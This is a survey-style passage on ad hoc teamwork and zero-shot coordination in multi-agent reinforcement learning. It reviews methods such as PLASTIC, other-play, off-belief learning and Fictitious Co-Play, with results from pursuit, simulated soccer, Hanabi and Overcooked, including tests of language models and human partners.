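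The results were similar with four attackers. The single policy scored in 35.0% of episodes, and the trial-and-error agent took about 12,000 episodes to overtake it. PLASTIC was significantly better than both from the third episode on. In both versions, PLASTIC ranked the correct team first 90% of the time after five episodes.

These experiments give better evidence that adaptation helps, because the agents differed mainly in how they chose a policy, but the benefit was only a few percentage points. The agent had practised with all seven teams and only had to recognise which one it was playing with, although Barrett and colleagues describe the teams as previously unknown. A test with strangers would leave the current team out of the library, as the pursuit experiments did. The soccer experiments also did not compare the results with those of the original teams, so they cannot show whether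 the newcomer played as well as the player it replaced.

### When no type in the library fits

PLASTIC relies on new teammates resembling old ones. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that if they don't, its performance may be arbitrarily bad.

The belief update does not reveal this problem, because it only compares the types with each other. Suppose that each of a teammate's moves has a 5% chance under the greedy model and a 1% chance under the considerate one. With η = 0.5, the belief in the greedy type would reach 98% after 100 such moves. The agent would then be almost certain of a model that predicts worse than random guessing, which would give each of a predator's five possible actions a 20% chance. It could detect this by also checking how well its leading model predicts the teammate's moves.

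It is less clear what the agent should do next. Learning a new policy from scratch takes too long. Barrett and colleagues suggest switching to a safe strategy with a guaranteed minimum result, but how to calculate one for ad hoc teamwork is still an open question. They also assume that teammates do not learn during play. Two PLASTIC agents in the same team would break this assumption, since each would keep adapting to the other.

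Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy proposed a closely related method, HBA, in 2013. It treats ad hoc teamwork as a Bayesian game, in which players are uncertain about each other's types. Experts supply the list of types, and the agent keeps a probability for each. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term payoff under these probabilities. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also applied HBA to tasks with people, according to *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023).

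Barrett and colleagues summarise later work by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy on what happens when the experts' types are wrong. They asked how accurate the types need to be for the agent to complete its task, which is a more useful standard than whether every detail is correct. In the lever game, for example, suppose a partner always pulls lever 3. A model that assigns lever 3 a 40% chance and divides the rest among the other levers is badly wrong, but it still leads the agent to pull lever 3. Similarly, in the pursuit experiments, even models that predicted the students' predators poorly led to useful actions. But an agent that doesn't know how its teammates behave can't easily check in advance whether its types are accurate enough.

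A recent experiment suggests that a fixed library can seriously hurt performance. *CooT* (2025) compares PLASTIC with a neural network that adapts to a partner's recent behaviour without choosing from a list of policies. On one layout of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, PLASTIC scored 19.4 and the network scored 38.3. The paper suggests that the library did not cover the test partners' behaviour well. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only one layout, and the two methods differ in other ways.

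### Learned descriptions of teammates

Many newer methods replace the list of types with a learned description. A neural network called an encoder turns the agent's observations of its teammates into a short list of numbers, which the agent's policy takes as an extra input. Similar teammates can get similar numbers, so the agent can represent a teammate that falls between two familiar ones.

*Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) keeps the library but uses it only as a starting point. It selects the best-matching past team as PLASTIC-Policy does, then uses the neural network trained with that team as a source for learning to play with the new one.

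Both approaches still need relevant experience. The encoder and the policy learn from a limited pool of teammates, so for a very different teammate the encoder may produce numbers that the policy has not learned to use.

### Controlling several agents in a team of strangers

In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024) study teams in which the designer controls several agents and the rest are strangers. The number of controlled agents can change between episodes. The simulated drop-in games of 2013 were similar in that each entrant supplied two players to a side.

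Training a single ad hoc agent and using copies of it can fail, as Wang and colleagues show with a small game. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Strangers choose 1 with probability 1/3.

A designer who controls one player wins 4/9 of the time whichever number that player chooses. If it chooses 1, both strangers must choose 0, with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. If it chooses 0, exactly one stranger must choose 1, with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. "Always choose 1" is therefore an optimal policy for a single newcomer, but two copies of it would lose every time. Two identical players that choose independently do best by choosing 1 with probability 1/3, which also wins 4/9 of the time. If one always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, they win whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. UT Austin Villa's two players divided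 their roles in a similar way for kickoffs in the drop-in games.

Wang and colleagues' method, POAM, trains the controlled agents together in teams with varying numbers of strangers. It uses an encoder that learns to represent the other agents by predicting their observations and actions. The researchers tested POAM in a pursuit game and in four battles from the video game StarCraft II, with teammates trained by five different learning algorithms.

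POAM reached higher final scores than the alternatives on three of the five tasks. On the other two, a version without the encoder eventually did about as well. Agents that were trained as the only newcomer in a team and then copied did well on only some tasks.

Wang and colleagues also tested POAM with teammates it had not met in training, which came from new training runs of the same five algorithms. POAM scored significantly higher than the version without the encoder on three tasks and slightly higher on the other two. The researchers had checked that separate runs produced incompatible conventions, so the new teammates differed from the familiar ones, but they may still have been more like them than agents from different laboratories would be. The controlled agents were also all of the same kind and could not communicate, and the researchers expect that POAM may do less well when agents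 need very different roles.

### Using the whole library at once

PLASTIC-Policy follows one stored policy at a time, but a new team may call for skills from several. Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, propose a method, GPAT, that considers all of them at every step without trying to identify the team. For each stored policy *i*, the agent has an estimate *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following that policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate in the whole library:

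$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\,\max_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

These estimates come from games with past teammates and could be misleading with new ones. If a past teammate collected fruit very quickly, the team's reward would have been high even when the agent stood still. Standing still would then seem like a good action, but it would be a poor one with a slower teammate. GPAT therefore bases its estimates on difference rewards, which count only the agent's own contribution to the team's result.

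When a single agent faces a new goal in an otherwise unchanged world, this rule guarantees that it will do at least as well as any stored policy would. The guarantee doesn't hold with new teammates, because they change how the world responds to the agent's actions. Nigam and colleagues tested GPAT in foraging, pursuit and Overcooked, and demonstrated it on real robots. GPAT avoids the risk of choosing the wrong team. Nigam (2026) reports in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams* that it works well if the library contains at least some relevant skills, but can struggle if the library contains none.

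In *PADiff*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also want the agent to be able to cooperate in more than one way. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise its expected reward, often settles on a single dominant behaviour. But a soccer player with the ball might need to pass to either of two teammates or shoot, depending on what the teammates do. PADiff uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use. The model starts with a random action and refines it in several steps, guided by the recent history of the game. During training, another part of the network predicts the teammates' goals, which helps the model choose actions that suit them.

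Chan and colleagues report an average improvement of 35.25% over earlier methods in three cooperative games. This doesn't show that the improvement came from having several ways of cooperating. An ordinary policy can also pass in one situation and shoot in another if it has enough information about its teammates, and PADiff's predictions may have provided some of that information.

### Teammates whose goals only partly overlap

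*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* drops the usual assumption of a shared goal, so the agent must also decide whether to cooperate at all. In one of its two games, two agents move around a grid with a reward tile in each corner. Both must reach the same corner to get a reward, and each corner is worth 1 point to some agents and nothing to others. An agent can also go to the centre alone for 0.2 points. If no corner is worth a point to both agents, each should go to the centre.

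In the other game, agents collect apples, oranges and plums, some of which take two agents to pick up. An agent can fail by going after fruit it doesn't want, waiting for help its teammate has no reason to give, or working alone when the teammate would have helped.

The paper's method, GRILL, first learns how to reach various goals by imitating recorded agents, then uses reinforcement learning to learn which goal to pursue. In the fruit game, it chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time and scored higher than three other methods. But when the agents shared at least some goals, it was slightly more likely than the other methods to miss opportunities to cooperate.

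The experiments also tested when modeling a teammate helps. Each agent displayed a signal of its goals, with some random error. When the signal was fairly accurate, adding a network that predicted the teammate's actions raised the average score in the fruit game by only 5.5%. With a much noisier signal, the gain was 95.2%, and without any signal it was 142.6%.

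## Hanabi: strong teams whose members fail with other partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who can see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players try to build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5, and the team scores a point for every card it places, so the top score is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in another player's hand. Each hint uses one of the team's eight tokens, and the team gets a token back when it discards a card or completes a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and it scores zero if it loses all three lives.

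Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell the players the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good teams therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content. Even beginners tend to assume that a teammate who points out a card wants them to play it. Agents that train together can develop a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the first card from the left.

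Programmers have written even more elaborate codes. A program called HatBot works out a recommended action for every other player, gives each action a number, and chooses a hint that communicates the sum. Each player can see everyone else's cards, so it can subtract the others' recommendations from the sum to find its own. A program with a similar code averages 24.89 points in five-player games, but its hints would be useless to a newcomer who didn't know the code.

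### Good pairs that could not be mixed

Bard and colleagues tested how well agents with different conventions play together. They trained 50 two-player teams independently with the same reinforcement learning method, ACHA, and selected agents from the ten best runs. They added the best agent from a second method, Rainbow. Each of the 11 agents played 1,000 games with a copy of itself and 1,000 with each of the others.

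All the agents averaged about 20 points or more when they played with copies of themselves. Scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any partner except their own copy. The results were similar in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

The agents' conventions explain why. In one ACHA team, a hint of any colour suggested discarding the fourth card, and the partner did so about 40% of the time. In another, the colour of the hint indicated which card to play. If agents from these two teams play together, one may hint that its partner should play a card, and the partner may discard a different one. Such mistakes can lose the pair all its points, because a pair that has placed 15 cards and then loses its last life scores 0.

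Bard and colleagues also paired ACHA agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program that averages 22.99 points when it plays with a copy of itself. SmartBot assumes that its partner is also SmartBot when it interprets the partner's moves. It crashed when ACHA agents made moves that SmartBot would never make. After simple repairs, the pairs scored zero.

### Why self-play predicts so little here

Self-play scores could not have shown which agents were better with strangers, because all the agents scored well in self-play. Nor could they have shown which training methods produce such agents. In their other-play paper, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. The methods' average self-play scores differed by at most 0.16 points, while their average cross-play scores ranged from 2.52 to 22.07.

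In simulated 3D soccer, by contrast, the strength of an entrant's standard team predicted its success with strangers fairly well, partly because a robot that walks fast can reach the ball and shoot even if it misunderstands its teammates. A Hanabi player has no equivalent of walking speed, and because it can't see its own cards, it depends on its partner for almost everything it needs to know. Among agents that know the rules well, much of the difference is in how they communicate.

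Scoring also differs between the two games. In drop-in soccer, both sides consist of strangers, and one side's goals count against the other, so the average goal difference over all players is zero however badly everyone coordinates. Hanabi has no opponent, so poor coordination directly lowers the score. The soccer players may also have played much worse than they did in their own teams, but the contests could not show it.

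In a 2018 Hanabi contest, an agent by James Goodman won both the track in which agents played with their own copies and the track with mixed teams, a result more like soccer's. But only five agents competed, and many Hanabi programs of the time used similar published rules, such as treating a hinted card as playable. The contest also let teams keep their points after losing all three lives. Goodman's agent tried to predict which of several known policies its partners were using, and Bard and colleagues doubt that this would work as well with agents built on different rules.

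### Other-play: shuffling the colours

Other-play, which the lever game introduced, prevents codes that depend on particular colours. The five colours are interchangeable in Hanabi, just as the nine full-value levers were. The numbers are not, because the players have to place them in order. Each training game works as follows:

1. The program draws a random relabelling of the colours for each agent, from the 120 that are possible.
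2. Each agent sees all the cards, stacks and hints in its own version of the colours, and the program translates its colour hints back.
3. The agents play the game and learn from the team's score, as in ordinary self-play.

In symbols, the training looks for the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where *J* is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling.

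Suppose two agents start to develop the code "blue means play your first card". When one hints "blue", the other sees a blue hint in only one game out of five. In the other games it sees a different colour and may do something else. The code fails most of the time, so the agents have no reason to keep it. The literal content of the hint is still useful, because the partner sees the cards and the stacks in the same relabelled colours. If the hint points out the next card for the blue stack, the partner might see it as the next card for the yellow stack, and can still play it.

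Hu and colleagues added other-play to an existing method called SAD. They also tested an extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable, safe to discard or neither. Every pair of agents trained with the same method played 10,000 games.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
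| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score by almost 13 points while barely lowering the self-play score. The extra task alone raised the cross-play score slightly more, although it doesn't shuffle anything. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on literal information and confident predictions, which separately trained partners are more likely to share.

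Shuffling the colours does not remove every code. One agent trained with other-play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling does not affect this code, because the meaning does not depend on which colour is named. Such codes were more common in larger neural networks. The agents with the simplest network coordinated almost perfectly with each other.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with their best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. They kept their points in these games, so both averages would be lower under the official rules. The result is encouraging for other-play, though a hand-written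 program designed to play with people had already averaged about 15 in an earlier study.

### Off-belief learning: taking hints literally

Other-play requires the designer to specify which parts of the game are interchangeable. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method without this requirement. The agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they came from a fixed, simple policy, π₀, but assumes that both players will follow the policy it is currently learning, π₁, from now on. If π₀ chooses its actions at random, the agent learns from a hint of "green" only that the cards are green, because a random player would not have meant anything more by it.

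In a small game that illustrates this, Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can guess which it is. The team gets 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses the team 5 points, or end the game, which gets the team 1 point. If Bob declines to guess, the team gets 0.5 points.

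Agents trained by self-play use the light to signal cat or dog. They earn 10 points with their training partners, but "on" means cat in some training runs and dog in others. When Hu and colleagues paired agents across ten runs, about half the pairs earned 10 points and the rest lost 10.

Off-belief learning leads to a different choice:

1. Bob assumes that Alice has acted at random so far, so the light tells him nothing. A guess is worth 0 points on average, and he declines for 0.5.
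2. Alice takes this into account. Using the light is worth 0.5 points and ending the game is worth 1.
3. If she removes the barrier, Bob can see the pet and will guess correctly, which is worth 10 − 5 = 5 points. She removes the barrier.

Every agent trained this way learns the same strategy, so any two of them earn 5 points together. This result depends on treating past and future actions differently. If Alice expected Bob to go on acting at random, she would expect to lose 5 points by removing the barrier, so her best choice would be to end the game for 1 point.

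In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues first train a neural network to predict an agent's hand from the history of the game, assuming that all earlier moves followed the policy π₀. Then, when the agent is learning the value of a move, the program replaces its real hand with one drawn from these predictions and simulates the partner's reply. This prevents private codes from developing, because a hint meant to signal something about the real hand would not fit the substituted one, and the agent would gain nothing by following it. Hu and colleagues proved that the method has only one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of actions, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy.

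The level 1 agent learned by treating past moves as random, so it takes every hint literally and misses useful clues. The researchers therefore repeat the process, using the level 1 agent as the new π₀ for level 2. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner gives hints for a sensible reason, and can infer that a hinted card is probably worth playing. Each later level builds on the one before it in the same way. These ways of reading hints are still conventions, but they follow from the previous level instead of from chance events in training.

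Hu and colleagues tested the agents in two-player games with copies of themselves, with agents from other runs of the same method, and with three unfamiliar partners. Rank Bot, trained with other-play, mostly uses number hints to tell its partner to play a card. Color Bot uses colour hints, because it received a small extra reward for them early in training. Clone Bot imitates how people played on an online platform.

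| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Color Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
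| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

K-level reasoning also builds up a series of levels, but each agent simply learns the best response to the level below.

The level 1 agents averaged almost 21 points without conventions, only about three fewer than the best self-play agents in the table. Private codes therefore help only slightly with a familiar partner, while SAD's agents lost more than 21 points with partners who didn't share their codes.

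Across the seven methods in the table, cross-play scores were a good predictor of scores with the human-like Clone Bot, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (calculated here). Self-play scores did not predict scores with Clone Bot (−0.04), and their correlation with cross-play scores was 0.36. Seven methods are a very small sample, and four of them are successive levels of the same method.

The score with Color Bot rises at each level, but the score with Rank Bot falls after level 2. Other-play has by far the best result with Rank Bot, which is unsurprising because Rank Bot is one of the five other-play agents. Hu and colleagues point out that their agents, unlike people, cannot adapt to a partner or establish a new convention during a game.

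### The objection that these agents adapt slowly

A cross-play test within one method shows only that an agent can play with partners trained the same way. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that off-belief agents did poorly when paired with agents trained by other methods. These methods included independent Q-learning, a basic method in which each agent treats its partner as part of the environment.

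Nekoei and colleagues argue that no fixed strategy is likely to suit every partner, so agents should also be able to adapt quickly. They measure this by adaptation regret, the number of points an agent loses while it is still learning to play with a new partner:

$$R_T=T\,C^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t\right]$$

Here *T* is the number of games, *C*ₜ is the score in game *t*, and *C** is the best possible score, which they set at 25. An agent that averages 15 points over 100 games has a regret of 1,000.

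Several kinds of agent continued training with five new partners, whose policies stayed fixed. All the agents needed a huge number of games to adapt well, often millions. With the most varied set of partners, the off-belief agent and the basic Q-learning agent started at about the same level. The Q-learning agent improved faster at first, but the off-belief agent later overtook it. Adding other-play to the basic methods made their adaptation worse.

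These numbers are far from what an ad hoc teammate could use. Bard and colleagues had suggested letting a newcomer watch just ten of its future teammates' games. But the agents tested had no special way of adapting and could only continue their ordinary training, which is slow for any new task. The experiment shows that good zero-shot play doesn't guarantee fast adaptation, not that fast adaptation is impossible. *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022) proposes choosing among stored policies during play instead. Nekoei and colleagues point out that this requires a stored policy similar to the partner's, which is also a weakness of PLASTIC.

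Researchers who work on zero-shot coordination can reply that their agents are meant to play only with partners whose designers used the same method. No player could understand a stranger's arbitrary private code at their first meeting. Nekoei and colleagues concede that it may be unreasonable to expect one algorithm to play well with any expert partner in Hanabi.

This reply holds only if two laboratories using the same method would produce compatible agents. Most studies only rerun one program with different random starting values. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, varied the program itself, including the type of neural network and many training details. They used other-play in Yokai, a different cooperative game, and kept the 11 of 22 versions that did well enough in self-play. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents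 from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

This result supports the usual cross-play test, at least for other-play. But one group wrote all the versions from the same base algorithm, so they probably differed less than versions from separate laboratories would. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for off-belief learning. Their experiment also doesn't address the main objection, which concerns partners trained by a different method.

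### Human stand-ins as test partners

People are the unfamiliar partners that matter most in practice, but experiments with them are expensive and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a Hanabi website. They first trained neural networks to imitate the players' moves, but these networks often failed in unfamiliar situations. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they scored zero about 71% of the time.

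To make the stand-ins more reliable, the researchers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated behaviour. The share of three-player games with a score of zero fell to 0.27%. After this training, the stand-ins still predicted people's moves almost as well as the agents trained only by imitation. They also gave hints about as often as people, and had about as much information as people about the cards they played.

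Dizdarević and colleagues have released only 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. They want to encourage methods that learn from little human data, partly in response to Nekoei and colleagues. An agent can learn how people play from these games, but only before the test. The stand-ins are available only through an online service. Researchers must register their experiment in advance and then get a single run of 1,000 games, so they can't keep adjusting an agent to the stand-ins until it scores well.

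The first two-player results were:

| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 20 |
| Trained with a population of partners | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Imitation followed by self-play | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 | 0 |
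| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0 |

All the agents that used human data had only the released games, except DeepSeek-R1, a language model, which received its information as text. For comparison, the stand-ins score 22.76 on average when they play with each other.

Off-belief learning did best although it used no human data. The pure imitator came last, although it predicted people's next moves better than any other agent. Predicting a person's usual move is evidently not enough to play well, because a few mistakes can lead to situations that the released games don't cover. A median of 0 means an agent scored nothing in at least half of its games. The gap between other-play's mean and median suggests that its games often went either quite well or very badly.

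In three-player games, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among the agents that kept to the data limit, with 14.62 points when given the conventions and 14.38 without them. But it played only 100 games because of the cost, and the researchers had no three-player off-belief agent to compare it with.

The stand-ins represent players who follow the H-group conventions, a published collection of strategies, because all the games came from such players. They combine these strategies in different ways, but a newcomer still has to fit in with one community rather than with partners who each have their own conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues also note that nobody has yet tested the stand-ins in games with real people.

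### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Language models may have an advantage in Hanabi because they were trained on what people write about games like it. Two different models could therefore share some conventions without having trained together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested this with two older models. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points with its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-mini players scored between these two averages.

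This looks more like the soccer results than Bard and colleagues' experiment, because a stronger player improved a weaker team. The evidence is preliminary and covers only one pair of models. Both models scored far below the best self-play agents, which score 24 points. They may have lost little in a mixed team because they had few private codes to lose.

More recent models still make the mistake that off-belief learning is designed to prevent. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had several of them play the cat and dog game. Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that a light that is on naturally means "cat", and GPT-5.2 that it naturally means "dog". In mixed pairs, the models scored well below the 5 points they could have earned by removing the barrier. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose to remove it. Hayler and colleagues report that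 the same kinds of failure occur in a simplified version of Hanabi.

Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier in about 75% of games to only about 5%, and in the rest it switched on the light. It acted as if its copy would know what the light meant, although even copies of the same model didn't consistently agree on this. Giving both players the same written principles for coordinating with a stranger did help, and the models then consistently removed the barrier and took the 5 points.

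## Overcooked: training with many partners in order to play with people

Unlike Hanabi players, the two cooks in the game Overcooked can see everything. Yet agents that cook well with copies of themselves often do much worse with people. Many researchers have used the game to test whether practising with a wide variety of partners prepares an agent for a new one.

### Five kitchens

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built the research version of Overcooked, based on a commercial video game. Two cooks on a small grid put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and take it to a serving counter. The team gets 20 points for each soup. At each step, a cook can move one cell, stand still or interact with the object in front of it.

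If both cooks try to enter the same cell at once, neither moves, as *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains. Two cooks who meet in a narrow passage can therefore block each other until one turns back. Carroll and colleagues designed five layouts with different difficulties:

| Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide |
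| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a separate area, one better placed for filling pots and the other for delivering soup |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks block each other unless they circle in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and serving counter |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it |

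### The first experiment with people

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of three that learned together. For a third kind of agent, they recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people on each layout and trained a neural network on half of the recordings to imitate the players. The agent then learned to cook with this imitator. A second imitator, trained on the other half, stood in for a human partner in the tests.

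The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. Some of this drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker cook than a self-play agent. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the stand-in as an approximate best response. The self-play agents scored well below this agent, while the agents that had trained with the other imitator came closer.

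Sixty people recruited online then played all five layouts, with each person paired with only one kind of agent. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than both other kinds on three layouts and about as well as the better of those kinds on the other two. Their overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than it had been with the stand-in. On some layouts, a person and one of these agents outscored two people playing together.

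The researchers left out 41 games, some because the person did nothing or the recording was too short, and many because the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With these games included, the advantage over the self-play agents was no longer significant (*p* = 0.06), but the advantage over the population-trained agents remained significant.

Many of the failures came from rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they played as if everyone would circle in a particular direction and kept bumping into people who didn't. People could learn to work around these habits during a game but the stand-in could not, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why the self-play agents did less badly with people than with the stand-in.

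### Fictitious Co-Play: many runs and several levels of skill

An agent that has met only one partner has little reason to learn other ways of cooking. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple way to produce more partners, called Fictitious Co-Play:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random starting values.
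2. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn from them at random.

Partners from separate runs follow different conventions, and the versions saved during each run differ in skill. Because the partners are frozen, they cannot adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them. The saved versions require no extra training, since each agent passes through these skill levels anyway.

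To see which kind of variety helped, Strouse and colleagues left out the earlier versions or varied the partners' neural networks. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps with three groups of new partners:

| Training partners | Human stand-in | Varied self-play agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three stages, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
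| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Variety in skill was important. With all three stages but only four training runs instead of 32, the agent had twelve partners and still delivered 8.4 soups with the human stand-in. It delivered only 4.7 after training with 32 experts, even though the experts came from more runs and so probably had more conventions.

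### What people thought of their partners

Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with several kinds of agent. After every two games, participants said which of the two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned 10 cents per soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, which implies a little over three soups per game across all partners.

People delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any other kind. These included a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that trained together, and an agent trained with an imitator of human play, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment (*p* < 0.001 for all three comparisons). People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, but its advantage over the agent trained with a human imitator was only just significant (*p* = 0.047).

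People's preferences did not always match their scores. They clearly preferred the agent trained with an imitator to the population-trained agent, though they delivered about as many soups with each. One participant noticed that some partners moved around people, while others got stuck until the person moved. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35% of time steps, more than the other agents on every layout except Forced Coordination, which suggests that it spent less time blocked. It also used both pots almost equally, as people did.

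This study shows that an agent can learn to cook with people without any recordings of them, but not that such recordings are useless. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout and used half of this data to build an imitator as a training partner. The agent trained with this imitator therefore practised with a single, rather crude model of a person, while the Fictitious Co-Play agent had 96 partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

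Self-play partners also lack personal preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person wanted to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. Agents trained only to earn points would rarely avoid an ingredient because of a preference, so more runs of the same training might not have helped.

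### BRDiv: partners that need different responses

A pool of 32 self-play agents may contain many near-duplicates. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* that making the partners act differently is not enough to prevent this. Suppose two agents earn a point by meeting at landmark A or landmark B. Partners that walk to A by ten different routes look varied, but going to A is the best response to all of them. An agent trained with these partners would go to A even when a new partner goes to B.

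The method in that paper, BRDiv, trains a set of partners together with a best response to each. It arranges their scores in a table, where *C*ᵢⱼ is the score of partner *i* with the best response to partner *j*, and looks for the partners that maximise

$$\text{BRDiv}=\sum_i C_{ii}+\sum_{i\neq j}(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+\sum_{i\neq j}(C_{ii}-C_{ji})$$

Each partner should score well with its own best response, and that best response should score badly with the other partners. With two partners that both go to A, all four scores are 1, and the total is 2 + 0 + 0 = 2. If one goes to A and the other to B, the mismatched pairs score 0, and the total rises to 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

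Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in a game like this one, in a foraging game, and in a simple cooking game of their own. Agents trained with BRDiv's partners did better with new partners than agents whose training partners merely behaved differently from one another. But the new partners in these tests were nearly optimal. BRDiv also requires each training partner to score well with its best response, so it favours skilled partners and leaves out the beginners that were so useful in Fictitious Co-Play.

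### CoMeDi: preventing sabotage

Rewarding low scores in mismatched pairs can also teach an agent to detect a stranger and then sabotage the game. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give an example from Overcooked. One cook puts a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A cook from the same team picks it up, and the two then make soup normally. If the plate stays where it is, the first cook treats its partner as a stranger and stops cooperating.

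Sarkar and colleagues call this opening move a handshake. It takes a familiar pair only a few steps, and it makes the two teams seem to have very different strategies when they may cook in exactly the same way. An agent can learn little from such a partner except the handshake.

Their method, CoMeDi, adds one team at a time. Each new team learns to score well in self-play and badly with the earlier team it is most compatible with. To discourage handshakes, CoMeDi adds a third kind of training game, called mixed-play. For a random number of steps, the moves come from a mixture of self-play and cross-play. The team then continues in self-play from that point, without being told of the switch, and learns to maximize its score.

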